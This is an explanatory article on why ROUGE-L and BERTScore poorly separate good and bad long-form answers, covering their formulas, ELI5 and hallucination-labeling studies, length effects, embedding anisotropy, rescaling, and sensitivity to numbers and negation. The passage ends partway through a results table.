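# Why ROUGE-L and BERTScore fail to separate long answers from language models, and what finer measures capture

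## How do ROUGE-L and BERTScore score a long answer?

Long-form question answering means answering questions that need a few sentences to several paragraphs, rather than just a name, a date or a yes. *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first large dataset for this task, built from about 270,000 threads on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". One question is "How do jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems?" The answers average 130 words, compared with 2 to 14 words in the six older question-answering datasets the paper lists.

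Researchers have not fully agreed on what counts as long-form question answering. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) collected the earlier definitions and wrote a stricter one, under which a question must express a single, well-defined need for information, call for a detailed answer of several sentences, and not ask for personal advice or opinion. Their annotators still agreed only moderately about which questions qualified. For scoring, though, it matters more that a question has more than one good answer. This is also true of opinion questions, so answers to them count as long-form answers here.

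Having people judge long answers is slow and expensive, so researchers usually have a program compare each one with a reference answer, normally written by a human in reply to the same question. Fan and colleagues used the reply with the most votes in each Reddit thread as the reference. In 63% of the threads, at least one other reply also passed their vote threshold, so the reference was not the only acceptable answer. For *FinLFQA* (Long, Hu and colleagues, 2025), annotators wrote reference answers of about 50 words to 1,008 questions on companies' quarterly reports, and finance experts then checked them.

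ROUGE-L and BERTScore, both still standard metrics, score an answer by its similarity to a reference answer. ROUGE-L counts shared words, while BERTScore compares learned vectors. LongEval is an evaluation campaign in which teams submit question-answering systems. Two entrants' papers, *Candidate-Constrained Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LongEval-RAG* (2026) and *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), report that LongEval's primary measures for long answers in 2026 were ROUGE-L and BERTScore F1 against a hidden set of reference answers.

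### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a question calls for six facts, and an answer states four things, three of which are among the six. Precision is the share of what the answer contains that is right, here 3/4. Recall is the share of the wanted facts that the answer contains, here 3/6. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

which comes to 0.6. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, F1 is only 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.55. This keeps a system from scoring well by writing down everything it can (high recall, low precision) or by stating one safe fact and stopping.

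Similarity metrics keep this arithmetic but count a word in the answer as "right" if the reference contains it or something close to it. They do not measure whether the answer is true.

### ROUGE-L: the longest shared sequence of words

The longest common subsequence (LCS) of two texts is the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, whether or not other words come between them.

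A program finds the length of the LCS by filling in a table with a row for each word of the reference and a column for each word of the answer. Where the two words match, the cell holds one more than the value diagonally above and to the left. Where they differ, it holds the larger of the values above it and to its left. The bottom-right cell holds the length of the LCS.

Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, divided this length by the number of words in each text. For a reference of m words and an answer of n words, recall is LCS/m and precision is LCS/n. Put these into the formula for F1 and it simplifies to

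ROUGE-L F1 = 2 · LCS / (m + n)

Lin's example uses "police killed the gunman" as the reference. "Police kill the gunman" shares three of four words in order and scores 0.75. "The gunman kill police", which reverses the event, scores 0.5 because its LCS with the reference is only "the gunman". "The gunman police killed" also scores 0.5. It contains both "the gunman" and "police killed", but in the wrong order, so the LCS can include only one of them.

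Suppose the reference answer to a financial question is "Net margin rose from 12% to 15% in 2024". (Net margin is the share of revenue a company keeps as profit.) Answer A copies the sentence but gets the final figure wrong, while Answer B gives the correct information in different words.

| Answer | Words | LCS with the reference (9 words) | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
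| A: "Net margin rose from 12% to 51% in 2024" | 9 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| B: "Profitability improved by three percentage points, reaching 15%" | 8 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

B is correct but imperfect, because it leaves out the year and the reader has to work out the 12% by subtraction. A would mislead anyone who relied on it. B shares only one word with the reference, "15%".

For longer texts, ROUGE-L can be computed in two ways, and papers do not always report which they used. PyPI's *Python ROUGE Implementation*, the page of a common software package, describes both. The first version treats each text as a single sequence of words. The second compares each reference sentence with every sentence of the answer and pools the words that matched anywhere. In Lin's example, one answer sentence matches the first and second words of a five-word reference sentence, and another matches the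 first, third and fifth, so together they cover four of the five. The first version heavily penalizes an answer that makes the same points as the reference in a different order, while the second penalizes it much less. The package can also strip endings such as "-ing" before matching, but this would not help B, because "rose" and "improved" have different stems.

The formula also limits the score of an answer longer than its reference. If a 200-word answer contains an entire 50-word reference, its F1 is 2 · 50/250, or 0.4.

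### BERTScore: matching tokens by their vectors

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore to give credit for paraphrase. In their example, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and two older word-matching metrics scored "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars".

BERTScore starts from a language model such as BERT or RoBERTa. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. The vector depends on the surrounding text, so "margin" has one vector in "net margin" and another in "the margin of the page". Tokens with similar uses tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, measures how close their directions are. It is 1 for vectors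 in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors in opposite directions.

BERTScore then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text. Write x₁ … xₘ for the token vectors of the reference and y₁ … yₙ for those of the answer:

recall R = (1/m) · Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

precision P = (1/n) · Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The matching is "greedy" in that it pairs each token with its best match regardless of the other pairings, so two tokens may share a match. The following example uses invented similarities, with "margin rose" as the reference and "profitability improved sharply" as the answer.

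| | profitability | improved | sharply |
|---|---|---|---|
| margin | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| rose | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Recall is the average of the highest values in each row, (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85. Precision is the average of the highest values in each column, (0.8 + 0.9 + 0.4)/3 = 0.70. F1 is 0.77, whereas ROUGE-L would be zero. Real BERTScore values fall in a narrower range, and Zhang and colleagues offer an optional rescaling to make them easier to read.

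In the net-margin example, B should do much better under BERTScore than it did under ROUGE-L, because "profitability" can pair with "margin" and "improved" with "rose". But A keeps most of its advantage, because eight of its nine words recur in the reference and "51%" can pair with two other percentages. BERTScore averages over the whole sentence, so the number that makes the answer false has the same weight as "from" or "in". Zhang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to tokens that occur in few of the reference texts. This helped on some data but not on others, and they left it out of most of their experiments.

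According to PyPI's *BERTScore*, the page for the software that Zhang and colleagues released, the default English model can take in at most 510 tokens, and the program cuts off the rest. An error in the last paragraph of a very long answer may therefore have no effect on the score. The score also depends on the model and on which of its layers supplies the vectors, so users are asked to publish a code that records their settings.

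Embedding cosine is a coarser method that compares whole texts instead of tokens. A sentence encoder, a model trained to place related texts near each other, turns each text into one vector, and the score is a single number, the cosine of the two vectors. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) used two such encoders alongside ROUGE-L and BERTScore. BERTScore also uses cosines, but it compares every token of one text with every token of the other and averages the best matches, so it has a precision and a recall, and one can trace a low score to particular words.

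All these metrics can use several references if a dataset has them. With ROUGE-L and BERTScore, researchers usually score the answer against each reference and keep the highest result. For embedding cosine, Krishnappa and colleagues averaged the scores instead.

### What the metrics were for

Lin designed ROUGE for summaries. Even a simple round of manual grading for the Document Understanding Conference, a US evaluation of summarization systems, required more than 3,000 hours of human work, and a program that agreed with the graders would save most of that time. Lin checked ROUGE against the conference's human scores from 2001 to 2003. For 100-word summaries of single documents, ROUGE-L correlated with the human ranking of systems at 0.83 in the 2001 data and 0.99 in the 2002 data, where 1 is perfect agreement. For 100-word summaries of several documents, the correlation was only 0.49 to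 0.65. Lin suspected that small samples partly explained the drop. The correlation was above 0.8 again for summaries of 200 and 400 words, so length alone was clearly not the cause.

The human graders in these tests estimated how much of one human-written summary's content the system's summary covered. So Lin's results show that ROUGE tracks human judgments of overlap with a reference. That is good evidence for ROUGE as a measure of quality only where overlap with one reference is a fair proxy for quality.

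Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the output of 363 systems, 351 for translation and 12 for image captions. Their main data came from 149 systems in WMT18, the 2018 round of a yearly translation competition. When they averaged the scores for each system, BERTScore F1 correlated with human ratings at 0.988 or more for six of the seven languages translated into English. The exception was Turkish, which had only five systems and a correlation of 0.499. BLEU, the older word-overlap metric for translation, already reached 0.97 for the same six languages.

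Agreement on single sentences was much lower. For translations into English, BERTScore's rank correlation with human judgments ranged from 0.26 to 0.55, still better than BLEU's for every language. Zhang and colleagues also mixed the outputs of real systems to create 10,000 artificial ones, drew 100 at a time, and checked whether the system with the top BERTScore also had the top human rating. It did in 14% to 82% of the draws, depending on the language. Even for translation, then, BERTScore was far better at ranking systems roughly than at picking the best of many similar ones.

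Results on image captions were more mixed. BERTScore recall had a correlation of 0.89 with the share of captions that people found at least as good as a human's, but F1, the figure most papers quote, reached only 0.32, and precision had a slightly negative correlation. ROUGE-L's correlation was 0.09. Precision may have done so badly because caption writers choose which details to mention, and it penalizes true details that no reference includes, though Zhang and colleagues do not test this explanation. They recommend F1 mostly on the basis of translation results.

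### Why a translation is easier to score than an explanation

The source sentence determines nearly all of a translation's meaning. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) calls such tasks "directed" because the output is a constrained transformation of the input, and distinguishes them from open-ended writing, where many continuations are plausible.

In *What Comes Next?*, Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) measured how much people's responses to the same input vary across tasks. Their datasets had several human responses to each of 500 sentences for translation, 2,000 sentences for simplification, 759 story prompts and 1,028 short dialogues. For each input, they computed how much pairs of responses differed in words, grammar and meaning. Translations of the same sentence differed little, as did simplifications. Dialogue replies varied the most on all three measures, and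 many pairs had no words in common. Stories varied almost as much as dialogue in words and meaning.

Giulianelli and colleagues attribute this variation to people choosing different things to communicate and wording the same thing differently. A translator chooses little besides the wording, and BERTScore can account for some differences in wording. Someone explaining how jellyfish live without brains also chooses what to say. One writer may describe the loose ring of nerve cells around the bell, while another may point out how little a jellyfish needs to decide, so neither text is a paraphrase of the other.

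The study did not include explanations, but researchers who work on them describe the same freedom. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) call the space of possible long answers large and "relatively unconstrained" compared with translation or summarization. *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021) states that in open-ended writing generally, two responses to a prompt can be equally valid even if they differ in meaning.

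Fan and colleagues knew of the problem when they released their dataset. As a partial remedy, they gave models the first 80% of the reference answer and scored only the continuation, reasoning that by then the writer has already settled on one way of answering. They also scored whole answers with ordinary ROUGE because they found its average over a dataset useful for ranking related models.

### Two jobs for one number

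Researchers use these metrics for two purposes, one of which is to rank models. For tasks with reference answers, *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) defines the best model as the one with the highest average score on a metric such as ROUGE or BERTScore. This definition assumes that a higher score means a better answer.

The other job is to score a relevant answer clearly higher than a fluent text about something else. Krishnappa and colleagues call this validity, and they call the ability to separate a better system from a worse one discriminative power. They point out that researchers tend to treat the two as a single property of a "good metric", although neither guarantees the other. For a question about jellyfish, a metric may score every answer about jellyfish above every answer about tax law, yet give a careful account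 of the jellyfish's nerve net the same score as a confused one.

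## Why does word overlap fail when many answers are valid?

Two good explanations of the same thing may share hardly any content words (the nouns, verbs and numbers that carry most of the information). They mostly share function words such as "the" and "so", words from the question, and habits of style. A bad answer can share all of these with the reference answer too.

For example, one question in ELI5 is "Why are almost all boats white?" Suppose the reference answer is "White paint reflects the sun, so the boat stays cool in the summer", and compare two invented answers:

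| Answer | Words | LCS with the reference (13 words) | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dark pigments fade at sea, and a pale hull shows fewer scratches" | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| "White is the color, so the boat is white in the end" | 12 | 7 | 0.56 |

The answer about pigments gives two more good reasons but scores zero. The other answer explains nothing, but it shares the sequence "white, the, so, the, boat, in, the" with the reference. Five of those seven words are function words, and "white" and "boat" come from the question. Longer texts nearly always share some function words, so real scores are rarely this extreme.

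Deutsch and Roth (2020), in *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, measured how much of the word overlap between news summaries and their references reflects shared information. They used ROUGE-1, which counts shared words in any order, and found that function words made up 54.6% of the matches in one dataset and 48.4% in another. In the first dataset, experts had marked the phrases that expressed the same information in both texts, and on average only 25% of the ROUGE-1 score came from words in those phrases. Each summary covered the same news articles as its reference, so two independent explanations may well share even less information. Some versions of ROUGE leave out function words, but researchers use those versions much less often.

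### The ELI5 experiments

In 2021, Krishna and colleagues built a system that topped the public leaderboard for ELI5, and then tested whether its ROUGE-L score meant anything. The system retrieved seven passages from Wikipedia for each question and generated an answer from them. The leaderboard compared each answer with all the human answers to the question, about 12 on average, and kept the highest score. Krishna and colleagues scored several other texts in the same way, including some that did not answer the question at all. These are their results on the validation questions, with ROUGE-L multiplied by 100:

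| Text | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG, a retrieval-based system from 2020 | 16.1 |
| A random answer from the training data | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR, another retrieval-based system | 18.5 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer, scored against the others | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |
| The two most similar human answers, scored against each other | 26.2 |

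A random answer to another question scored as well as RAG, and copying the question five times beat both retrieval-based systems from earlier work. On a separate test set, copying the question scored only 16.9, which still beat RAG's 14.1.

The new system also scored higher than the longest human answer. But when Krishna and colleagues showed volunteers both answers in 203 comparisons, they preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14% of the time, and the rest were ties. The volunteers said both answers were often fluent and similar in style, but one eventually wandered off topic. So ROUGE-L ranked the system and the humans in the wrong order. The comparison was not perfectly even, because the longest human answer had one fewer reference to match, since it could not be scored against itself. Its length may also have helped it with the volunteers, because people often prefer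 longer answers. Neither seems likely to explain a preference of almost five to one.

In one of their examples, a human answer to a question about shielding electronics from solar flares scored 18.6. A random training answer about "fast lanes" scored 19.4, and a generated answer that kept returning to how expensive the protection would be scored 24.8.

Krishna and colleagues also ran a control in which they replaced the retrieved passages with random paragraphs from Wikipedia. ROUGE-L barely changed, from 24.42 to 24.20. People could hardly tell the two sets of answers apart either, so the similar scores don't indicate a failure of the metric: 40% preferred the answers based on the retrieved passages, 33% preferred those based on random ones, and 27% saw no difference. A system can therefore lead a ROUGE-L leaderboard without using the documents it retrieves. One likely reason is that at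 least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training data, so the model could often rely on what it had learned in training.

### How much room is left for quality?

If even good answers overlap little with each other, an overlap metric can't score them much higher than bad ones. On ELI5, the two most similar human answers to a question scored 26.2 against each other, only 10 points above a random answer.

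The human figure may be too low as a ceiling, because people who reply on Reddit can read the earlier replies and may deliberately make a different point. For another estimate, Krishna and colleagues took the answers to the seven training questions most similar to each validation question and kept the answer with the highest ROUGE-L. This gave 28.5, which is higher than the human figure but still leaves a narrow range.

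Recent models show the same pattern even when they write their answers independently. In *Reading Between the Chapters*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) created 1,853 questions about 14 novels and story collections, each of which requires the reader to connect distant parts of a book. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.7 Sol each wrote a reference answer to every question. GPT-6 Astra graded the answers without knowing which model had written them, and both sets averaged 91.4 out of 100. Yet when the two models' answers to the same question were compared with each other, their average ROUGE-L was only 20 out of 100.

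The difference in length cannot explain such a low score. The references averaged 31 and 51 words, and a 31-word text contained entirely in a 51-word one would score 76. The two models used mostly different words and probably included different details.

Sumit and colleagues also scored their own question-answering system's answers against these references. On 1,119 questions, the system's average ROUGE-L was 16, four points below the score between the two good references. An LLM judge found that 17% of the system's answers contradicted the reference or were about the wrong events or characters. The ROUGE-L average combines right and wrong answers, so it can't be used to measure how well the metric separates them. But it does show that a score of 16 or 20 alone is weak evidence of whether an answer is right.

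The same problem arises in law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports ROUGE only as a supporting measure, because even good free-form legal answers score low and the scores do not measure legal correctness.

### Do more references help?

Collecting more reference answers makes a good answer more likely to resemble one of them, but it also gives a bad answer more chances to match. When researchers keep an answer's highest score over all references, an additional reference can raise that score but never lower it, whether the answer is good or bad.

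ELI5 had about 12 references per question, and its scores still fell in a narrow range. Krishnappa and colleagues used 11,528 opinion questions from Reddit, with a median of 14 human replies per question and a mean of 56. They scored five models' answers against every reply and kept each answer's highest ROUGE-L score. The models averaged between 16.7 and 21.8. For a random baseline, the researchers scored an answer to a different question against each question's replies, and the average was 12.3.

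With this many references, ROUGE-L still gave relevant answers higher scores than irrelevant ones on average. But an answer on the wrong topic could get more than half of each model's score. The replies were also a mix of jokes, anecdotes and arguments, so the reply that best matched an answer was not necessarily a good answer itself.

Neither study varied only the number of references, so they do not show how much each extra reference helps. The replies in the second study were also short, with a median of 17 words. Still, good answers came nowhere near a high score even with dozens of references. For them to score high, the references would have to cover most sensible answers and most ways of wording them.

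### Length can push the score either way

On ELI5, longer answers did better. Krishna and colleagues cut their system's answers to a fixed share of their length and scored them again:

| Average length in tokens | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| 18 | 17.4 |
| 37 | 20.8 |
| 93 | 23.4 |
| 187 (uncut) | 24.4 |

A short answer cannot cover much of a long reference, so its recall is low. Each added sentence brings more function words and topic words that might match. To test whether length alone raises the score, Krishna and colleagues repeated the 18-token versions to the length of the originals. The score rose only from 17.4 to 18.2, so most of the gain from longer answers came from new text, though not necessarily from better information.

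When the references are short, the effect reverses. Human replies in Krishnappa and colleagues' dataset averaged 19 words. The two models with the highest ROUGE-L scores, Falcon3 and Qwen2.5, averaged 15 and 12 words, while the other three averaged 27 to 33.

Both effects follow from the formula for F1, which caps the score when the two texts differ in length. A system can therefore raise its score by learning the usual length of the references.

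Some researchers avoid the penalty on long answers by relying mainly on recall. *Towards Evolving Context Parameterization for Large Language Models* (2026) also reports precision and F1, but uses recall as its main measure of word overlap because its references are concise, and precision and F1 penalize correct answers for being wordy. However, recall doesn't penalize extra content. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that a model could score high on recall by giving several wrong answers alongside the right one.

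### When the wrong answer has the right words

Word overlap also makes the opposite error, giving a high score to a false answer that resembles the reference, as with the wrong net margin earlier. In a short example from *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a model was asked how many episodes a season of *Grey's Anatomy* had. It answered "23 episodes", but the reference was "24 episodes". One of the two words matches, so ROUGE-L F1 is 0.5. Another question asked for one element that a topographic map shows. The model correctly answered "Elevation" but scored zero because the reference was "Relief".

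These errors affect research on hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that language models sometimes produce. To test a hallucination detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. Many have used ROUGE-L to decide this, counting an answer as correct if its F1 reaches a threshold such as 0.3 and as a hallucination otherwise.

The 0.3 threshold strictly limits answer length. If the reference is a single word, an answer that contains it scores 2/(1 + n), where n is the number of words in the answer, so any answer of six words or more falls below the threshold. One model was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and replied that the book "was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813". The reference was "1813", so the 12-word reply scores 0.15 and counts as a hallucination.

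*The Illusion of Progress* tested the effect of such labels on three sets of factual questions, using answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. An LLM judge (GPT-4o mini) labeled the same answers, and three people checked each of 200 Mistral answers. These annotators found that only 40% of the answers below the ROUGE threshold were wrong, compared with 74% of those the LLM judge rejected. Both methods caught 96% of the wrong answers. (One passage in the paper describes ROUGE as having high precision and missing many errors, but the paper's table and abstract report the reverse.) The sample of 200 deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so the 40% does not apply to ordinary answers.

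The difference was also large on full datasets. On NQ-Open, a set of 3,610 questions from Google searches, Mistral's accuracy was 7.8% by ROUGE and 39.0% by the judge. ROUGE could also reverse the result of an experiment. When the researchers added five examples of brief answers to Llama's prompt, its accuracy rose from 24.2% to 28.1% by ROUGE but fell from 43.2% to 29.2% by the judge. Llama copied the brief format, but it also refused 692 questions, up from 139.

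ROUGE labels made detectors look much better than they were. A common measure of a detector's performance is AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. One detector uses perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned lower probabilities to its own words. On Mistral's NQ-Open answers, this detector had an AUROC of 0.852 with the ROUGE labels but only 0.584 with the judge's. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, calculated relative to the lower figure. Relative to 0.852, the drop is 31%.

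The best evidence that length was responsible comes from a detector that measured only answer length. It scored 0.934 with the ROUGE labels and 0.634 with the judge's, so length alone was almost enough to predict which answers ROUGE would count as wrong. The effect varied between models, though. For Llama without example answers, the perplexity detector's average over the three datasets hardly changed, from 0.715 to 0.725.

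### Errors that favor some methods over others

Noisy labels do less harm when their errors are random. Santilli and colleagues prove that random errors, unrelated to a detector's scores, can pull its AUROC toward 0.5 but do not systematically favor one detector over another. If the errors are related to something that also affects the detector, such as answer length, they can make the detector look better or worse than it is.

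One common error detector multiplies the probabilities that the model gave to each token in its answer and treats a low result as a warning sign. Longer answers tend to get lower results because every probability is below 1. ROUGE-L F1 is also lower for long answers when the references are short. If ROUGE-L F1 is used to label answers as good or bad, both the detector and the labels will tend to mark long answers as bad, and the detector will appear to find errors that may not exist.

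Santilli and colleagues tested this with eight kinds of detector, four models and four datasets. Changing only the labeling method changed the ranking of the detectors. Simple length counts were competitive with the detectors when the labels came from ROUGE, but came last when the labels came from an LLM judge.

They also had four people label each of 450 answers, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce:

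| Method of labeling answers | Kappa with the human labels |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.5 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L recall, threshold 1.0 | 0.71–0.75 |
| LLM judge | 0.80–0.85 |
| Another human annotator | 0.83–0.86 |

The standard threshold of 0.5 from earlier studies did no better than chance here. Lowering it to 0.1 helped a lot, but the best threshold depended on the dataset and on how wordy the answers were, so researchers cannot rely on one chosen in advance. Recall did much better because each question had a single short answer, and the main thing to check was whether the response contained it.

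Both studies used short factual questions, so their error rates do not carry over to long-form answers. The length problem is unusually severe with a one-word reference and would be milder with a reference of several paragraphs. But a good long-form answer may also make entirely different points from the reference, a problem these datasets mostly avoid.

### The same evidence in different words

Results from LongEval in 2026 suggest that wording can also obscure comparisons between current systems. *Candidate-Constrained Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LongEval-RAG* compared nine versions of a system. Each version retrieved evidence from ten documents supplied for each question and passed it to the same language model. Two of the nine had the same effective settings throughout and served as a control.

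One of these two versions scored 15.5 on ROUGE-L and the other 14.7. All nine versions scored between 14.7 and 16.7, so two versions with the same settings differed by 40% of the full range. The team attributes the difference mainly to how the model worded its final answers, but did not test this by generating the answers repeatedly. With just 47 questions, a gap of 0.8 points could easily be chance. Either way, a gap of that size is not evidence that one version retrieves better than another.

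ROUGE-L identified one plainly failing system, the organizers' naive baseline, which scored 8.2 and for which only 20% of the cited documents were relevant. But among the better systems, ROUGE-L was a poor guide to content. The version with the highest ROUGE-L scored 16.7 and covered 29% of the facts the organizers were looking for, while another version scored 15.7 and covered 37%.

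## Why do BERTScore values bunch together?

Unlike ROUGE-L, BERTScore can give credit for different wording. But studies that use it often report nearly the same score for very different models. In one test in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters scored between 0.832 and 0.856.

Scores can bunch together for two reasons, which people often confuse. The metric may have a narrow range, so that even a large difference in quality produces a small difference in score. Or its signal may be weak, meaning that the score depends little on the quality of the answer. A narrow range does little harm by itself. People's heights in kilometers lie close together, but they still show who is taller. A weak signal is worse, because rescaling can't add information that the scores lack.

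It is impossible to tell from close scores alone which of the two is responsible, or whether the models were about equally good. In the test above, the average quality ratings also differed little, from about 3.6 to 3.9. It is more informative to compare BERTScore with a second measure that does separate the systems. *Omni-StoryBench for Evaluating Story-Grounded Omnimodal Generation* (2026) compared it with the average of three LLM judges for 32 system configurations. On a scale from 0 to 10, BERTScore ranged only from 8.0 to 9.1, while the judges' scores ranged from 3.3 to 9.4. The two rankings still agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.70, so BERTScore provided a usable signal despite its narrow range. This was a fairly easy test, though, because some configurations were far better than others.

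### Why unrelated texts score so high

In the models that supply BERTScore's vectors, the cosine between two unrelated words is usually well above 0. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured this in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 by averaging the cosines between randomly chosen words from different sentences. If the vectors pointed equally in all directions, the average would be 0. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in the twelfth and last layer. It was also above 0 in every layer of BERT. This property, called anisotropy, means that the vectors all lie in a narrow cone instead of spreading out.

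*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) traced the effect to a small number of "rogue" dimensions. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, and the terms for these few dimensions account for most of the total. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 100/101, or about 0.99, because both have a large first value. Without the first dimension, their cosine would be 0, so the large shared value hides nearly all of the difference between them.

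BERTScore raises its lowest scores further by keeping only the best match for each token. Suppose the cosines between unrelated tokens are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A token's best match will then average about 0.75 if the other text has 10 tokens, and about 0.85 if it has 100. Real cosines are not independent, so these averages are only illustrative. Real texts also share function words, which probably raises scores more, since Ethayarajh found that two uses of the same word are on average more similar than two different words.

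The floor depends on length. Recall uses each reference token's best match in the answer, so a longer answer can raise recall without adding anything relevant. Likewise, a longer reference can raise precision.

### What rescaling changes

Zhang and colleagues noticed the narrow range and proposed a correction. For each language and model, they made a million pairs of random sentences from the web and averaged the BERTScores of these pairs. They call the result the baseline, b, and rescale each score as

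rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

After rescaling, a pair of random sentences scores about 0, and a perfect match still scores 1. In an example on the page for Zhang and colleagues' software, a raw F1 of 0.959 becomes 0.759, which implies that the baseline b, the average raw score for random pairs, is about 0.83 for the default English model. A raw score of 0.87 is therefore only about 0.04 above what two random sentences would get, and does not mean 87% agreement. Krishnappa and colleagues found that real answers to Reddit questions scored only one to three points out of 100 above mismatched ones.

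If two language models have average scores of 0.875 and 0.870, rescaling with b = 0.83 changes these to 0.265 and 0.235. The gap grows from 0.005 to 0.03, nearly six times as large, but the spread of scores for single answers grows by the same factor. A standard deviation of 0.02, for example, becomes about 0.12. The effect size, which is the gap divided by the standard deviation, therefore stays at 0.25, and the order of the models does not change. Zhang and colleagues state that rescaling does not affect BERTScore's ability to rank systems or its correlation with human ratings, and that they intend it only to make scores easier to read.

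Rescaling BERTScore against a baseline can also mislead readers who take 0 to mean "unrelated" for texts of any length. The baseline comes from pairs of sentences, so two unrelated answers of several paragraphs may score above 0.

### How one wrong figure disappears in the average

Suppose an answer of 100 tokens gets one figure wrong, which lowers that token's best-match similarity from 0.95 to 0.85. Precision is the average over all 100 tokens, so it falls by 0.10/100, or 0.001. If the reference is equally long and the similarity for its own figure falls by the same amount, recall and F1 also fall by 0.001. Rescaling increases this difference to 0.006, but it magnifies all other differences by the same factor.

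Harmless changes in wording can easily lower precision more than an error does. If the writer replaces ten words with synonyms and each match falls by 0.02, precision drops by 0.002, twice the drop from the wrong figure. This arithmetic may somewhat understate the effect of an error, because the vectors depend on context and changing a word also slightly shifts its neighbors' vectors.

BERTScore is still better than word overlap at detecting some changes in meaning. Zhang and colleagues tested it on pairs of questions with nearly the same words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". A metric should score true paraphrases above pairs like this one, whose meanings differ. The AUROC was 0.685 for BERTScore F1 and 0.536 for ROUGE-L, where 0.5 is chance. On ordinary question pairs, BERTScore reached 0.761.

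### Changed numbers

*FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset for testing BERTScore on numbers. In one example, two sentences about a company's revenue differ only in whether the increase is 2% or 20%, and their BERTScore is 0.97. In another, "Revenue increased by 4%" scores 0.976 against the same sentence with 40%, but only 0.964 with 3.56%, which is much closer in meaning.

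They attribute this to how the model splits numbers into tokens. "3.56" becomes three tokens ("3", "." and "56"), while "4" and "40" are one token each and match easily. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

For the main experiment, they changed one number at a time in sentences from company filings, financial news and social media. Some changes were random increases or decreases, while others followed rules, such as adding a decimal or shifting a date. They then tested whether smaller changes got higher scores. These are the results for a standard BERT model, where guessing would give 50%:

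| Test | Random changes | Rule-based changes |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentence: the closest number scores above the farthest | 92% | 83% |
| Two different sentences: the smaller change scores higher | 67% | 48% |

BERTScore responds to the size of a numerical error when the rest of the sentence is identical, but if the wording also differs, the effect of the number is too small to distinguish from the effect of the surrounding words. Evaluating long answers is more like the second case, because two models rarely write the same sentence with only the figure changed.

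But the 48% figure probably makes BERTScore look worse than it is. The researchers ranked changes by absolute difference, so going from 1,000 to 1,100 counts as a larger change than going from 2 to 20. Some of the rule-based changes, such as "110 million" to "0.11 billion", do not alter the meaning.

*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) searched for harmful edits that leave BERTScore high. Many of the edits it found changed numbers, dates, pronouns or articles, and some raised the score slightly. But such a search finds the worst cases. When the researchers turned their findings into general rules, such as switching pronouns, BERTScore stayed high on only some of the texts.

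### Negation

A negated sentence can keep nearly all its words while meaning the opposite. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes an earlier experiment with 20 sentence pairs, in which BERTScore and similar metrics gave high scores to negated sentences. It also describes earlier evidence that the problem begins in the underlying model. When BERT had to fill in the category a thing belongs to, it gave the same word whether the sentence said the thing was or was not a member.

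Mehta, Ojo and Curry (2026), in *Understanding the gap in evaluation frameworks and metrics for RAG-based question-answering system*, a paper for the ELMKE workshop, compared negation with other changes. They took answers from four question-answering datasets and had a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, rewrite them in eight ways. They then selected 500 rewrites and checked by hand whether each still matched the original answer. A good metric should give higher scores to the rewrites that kept the meaning than to those that changed it, and the AUROC measures how often it does. Some of their results were:

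| Kind of rewrite | Metric | AUROC | Metric for comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | BERTScore recall | 0.77 | LLM judge | 0.83 |
| Passive voice and indirect speech | BERTScore | 0.74–0.85 | Word recall | 0.18 and 0.09 |
| Reordering | BERTScore | 0.42–0.44 | Embedding similarity | 0.71 |
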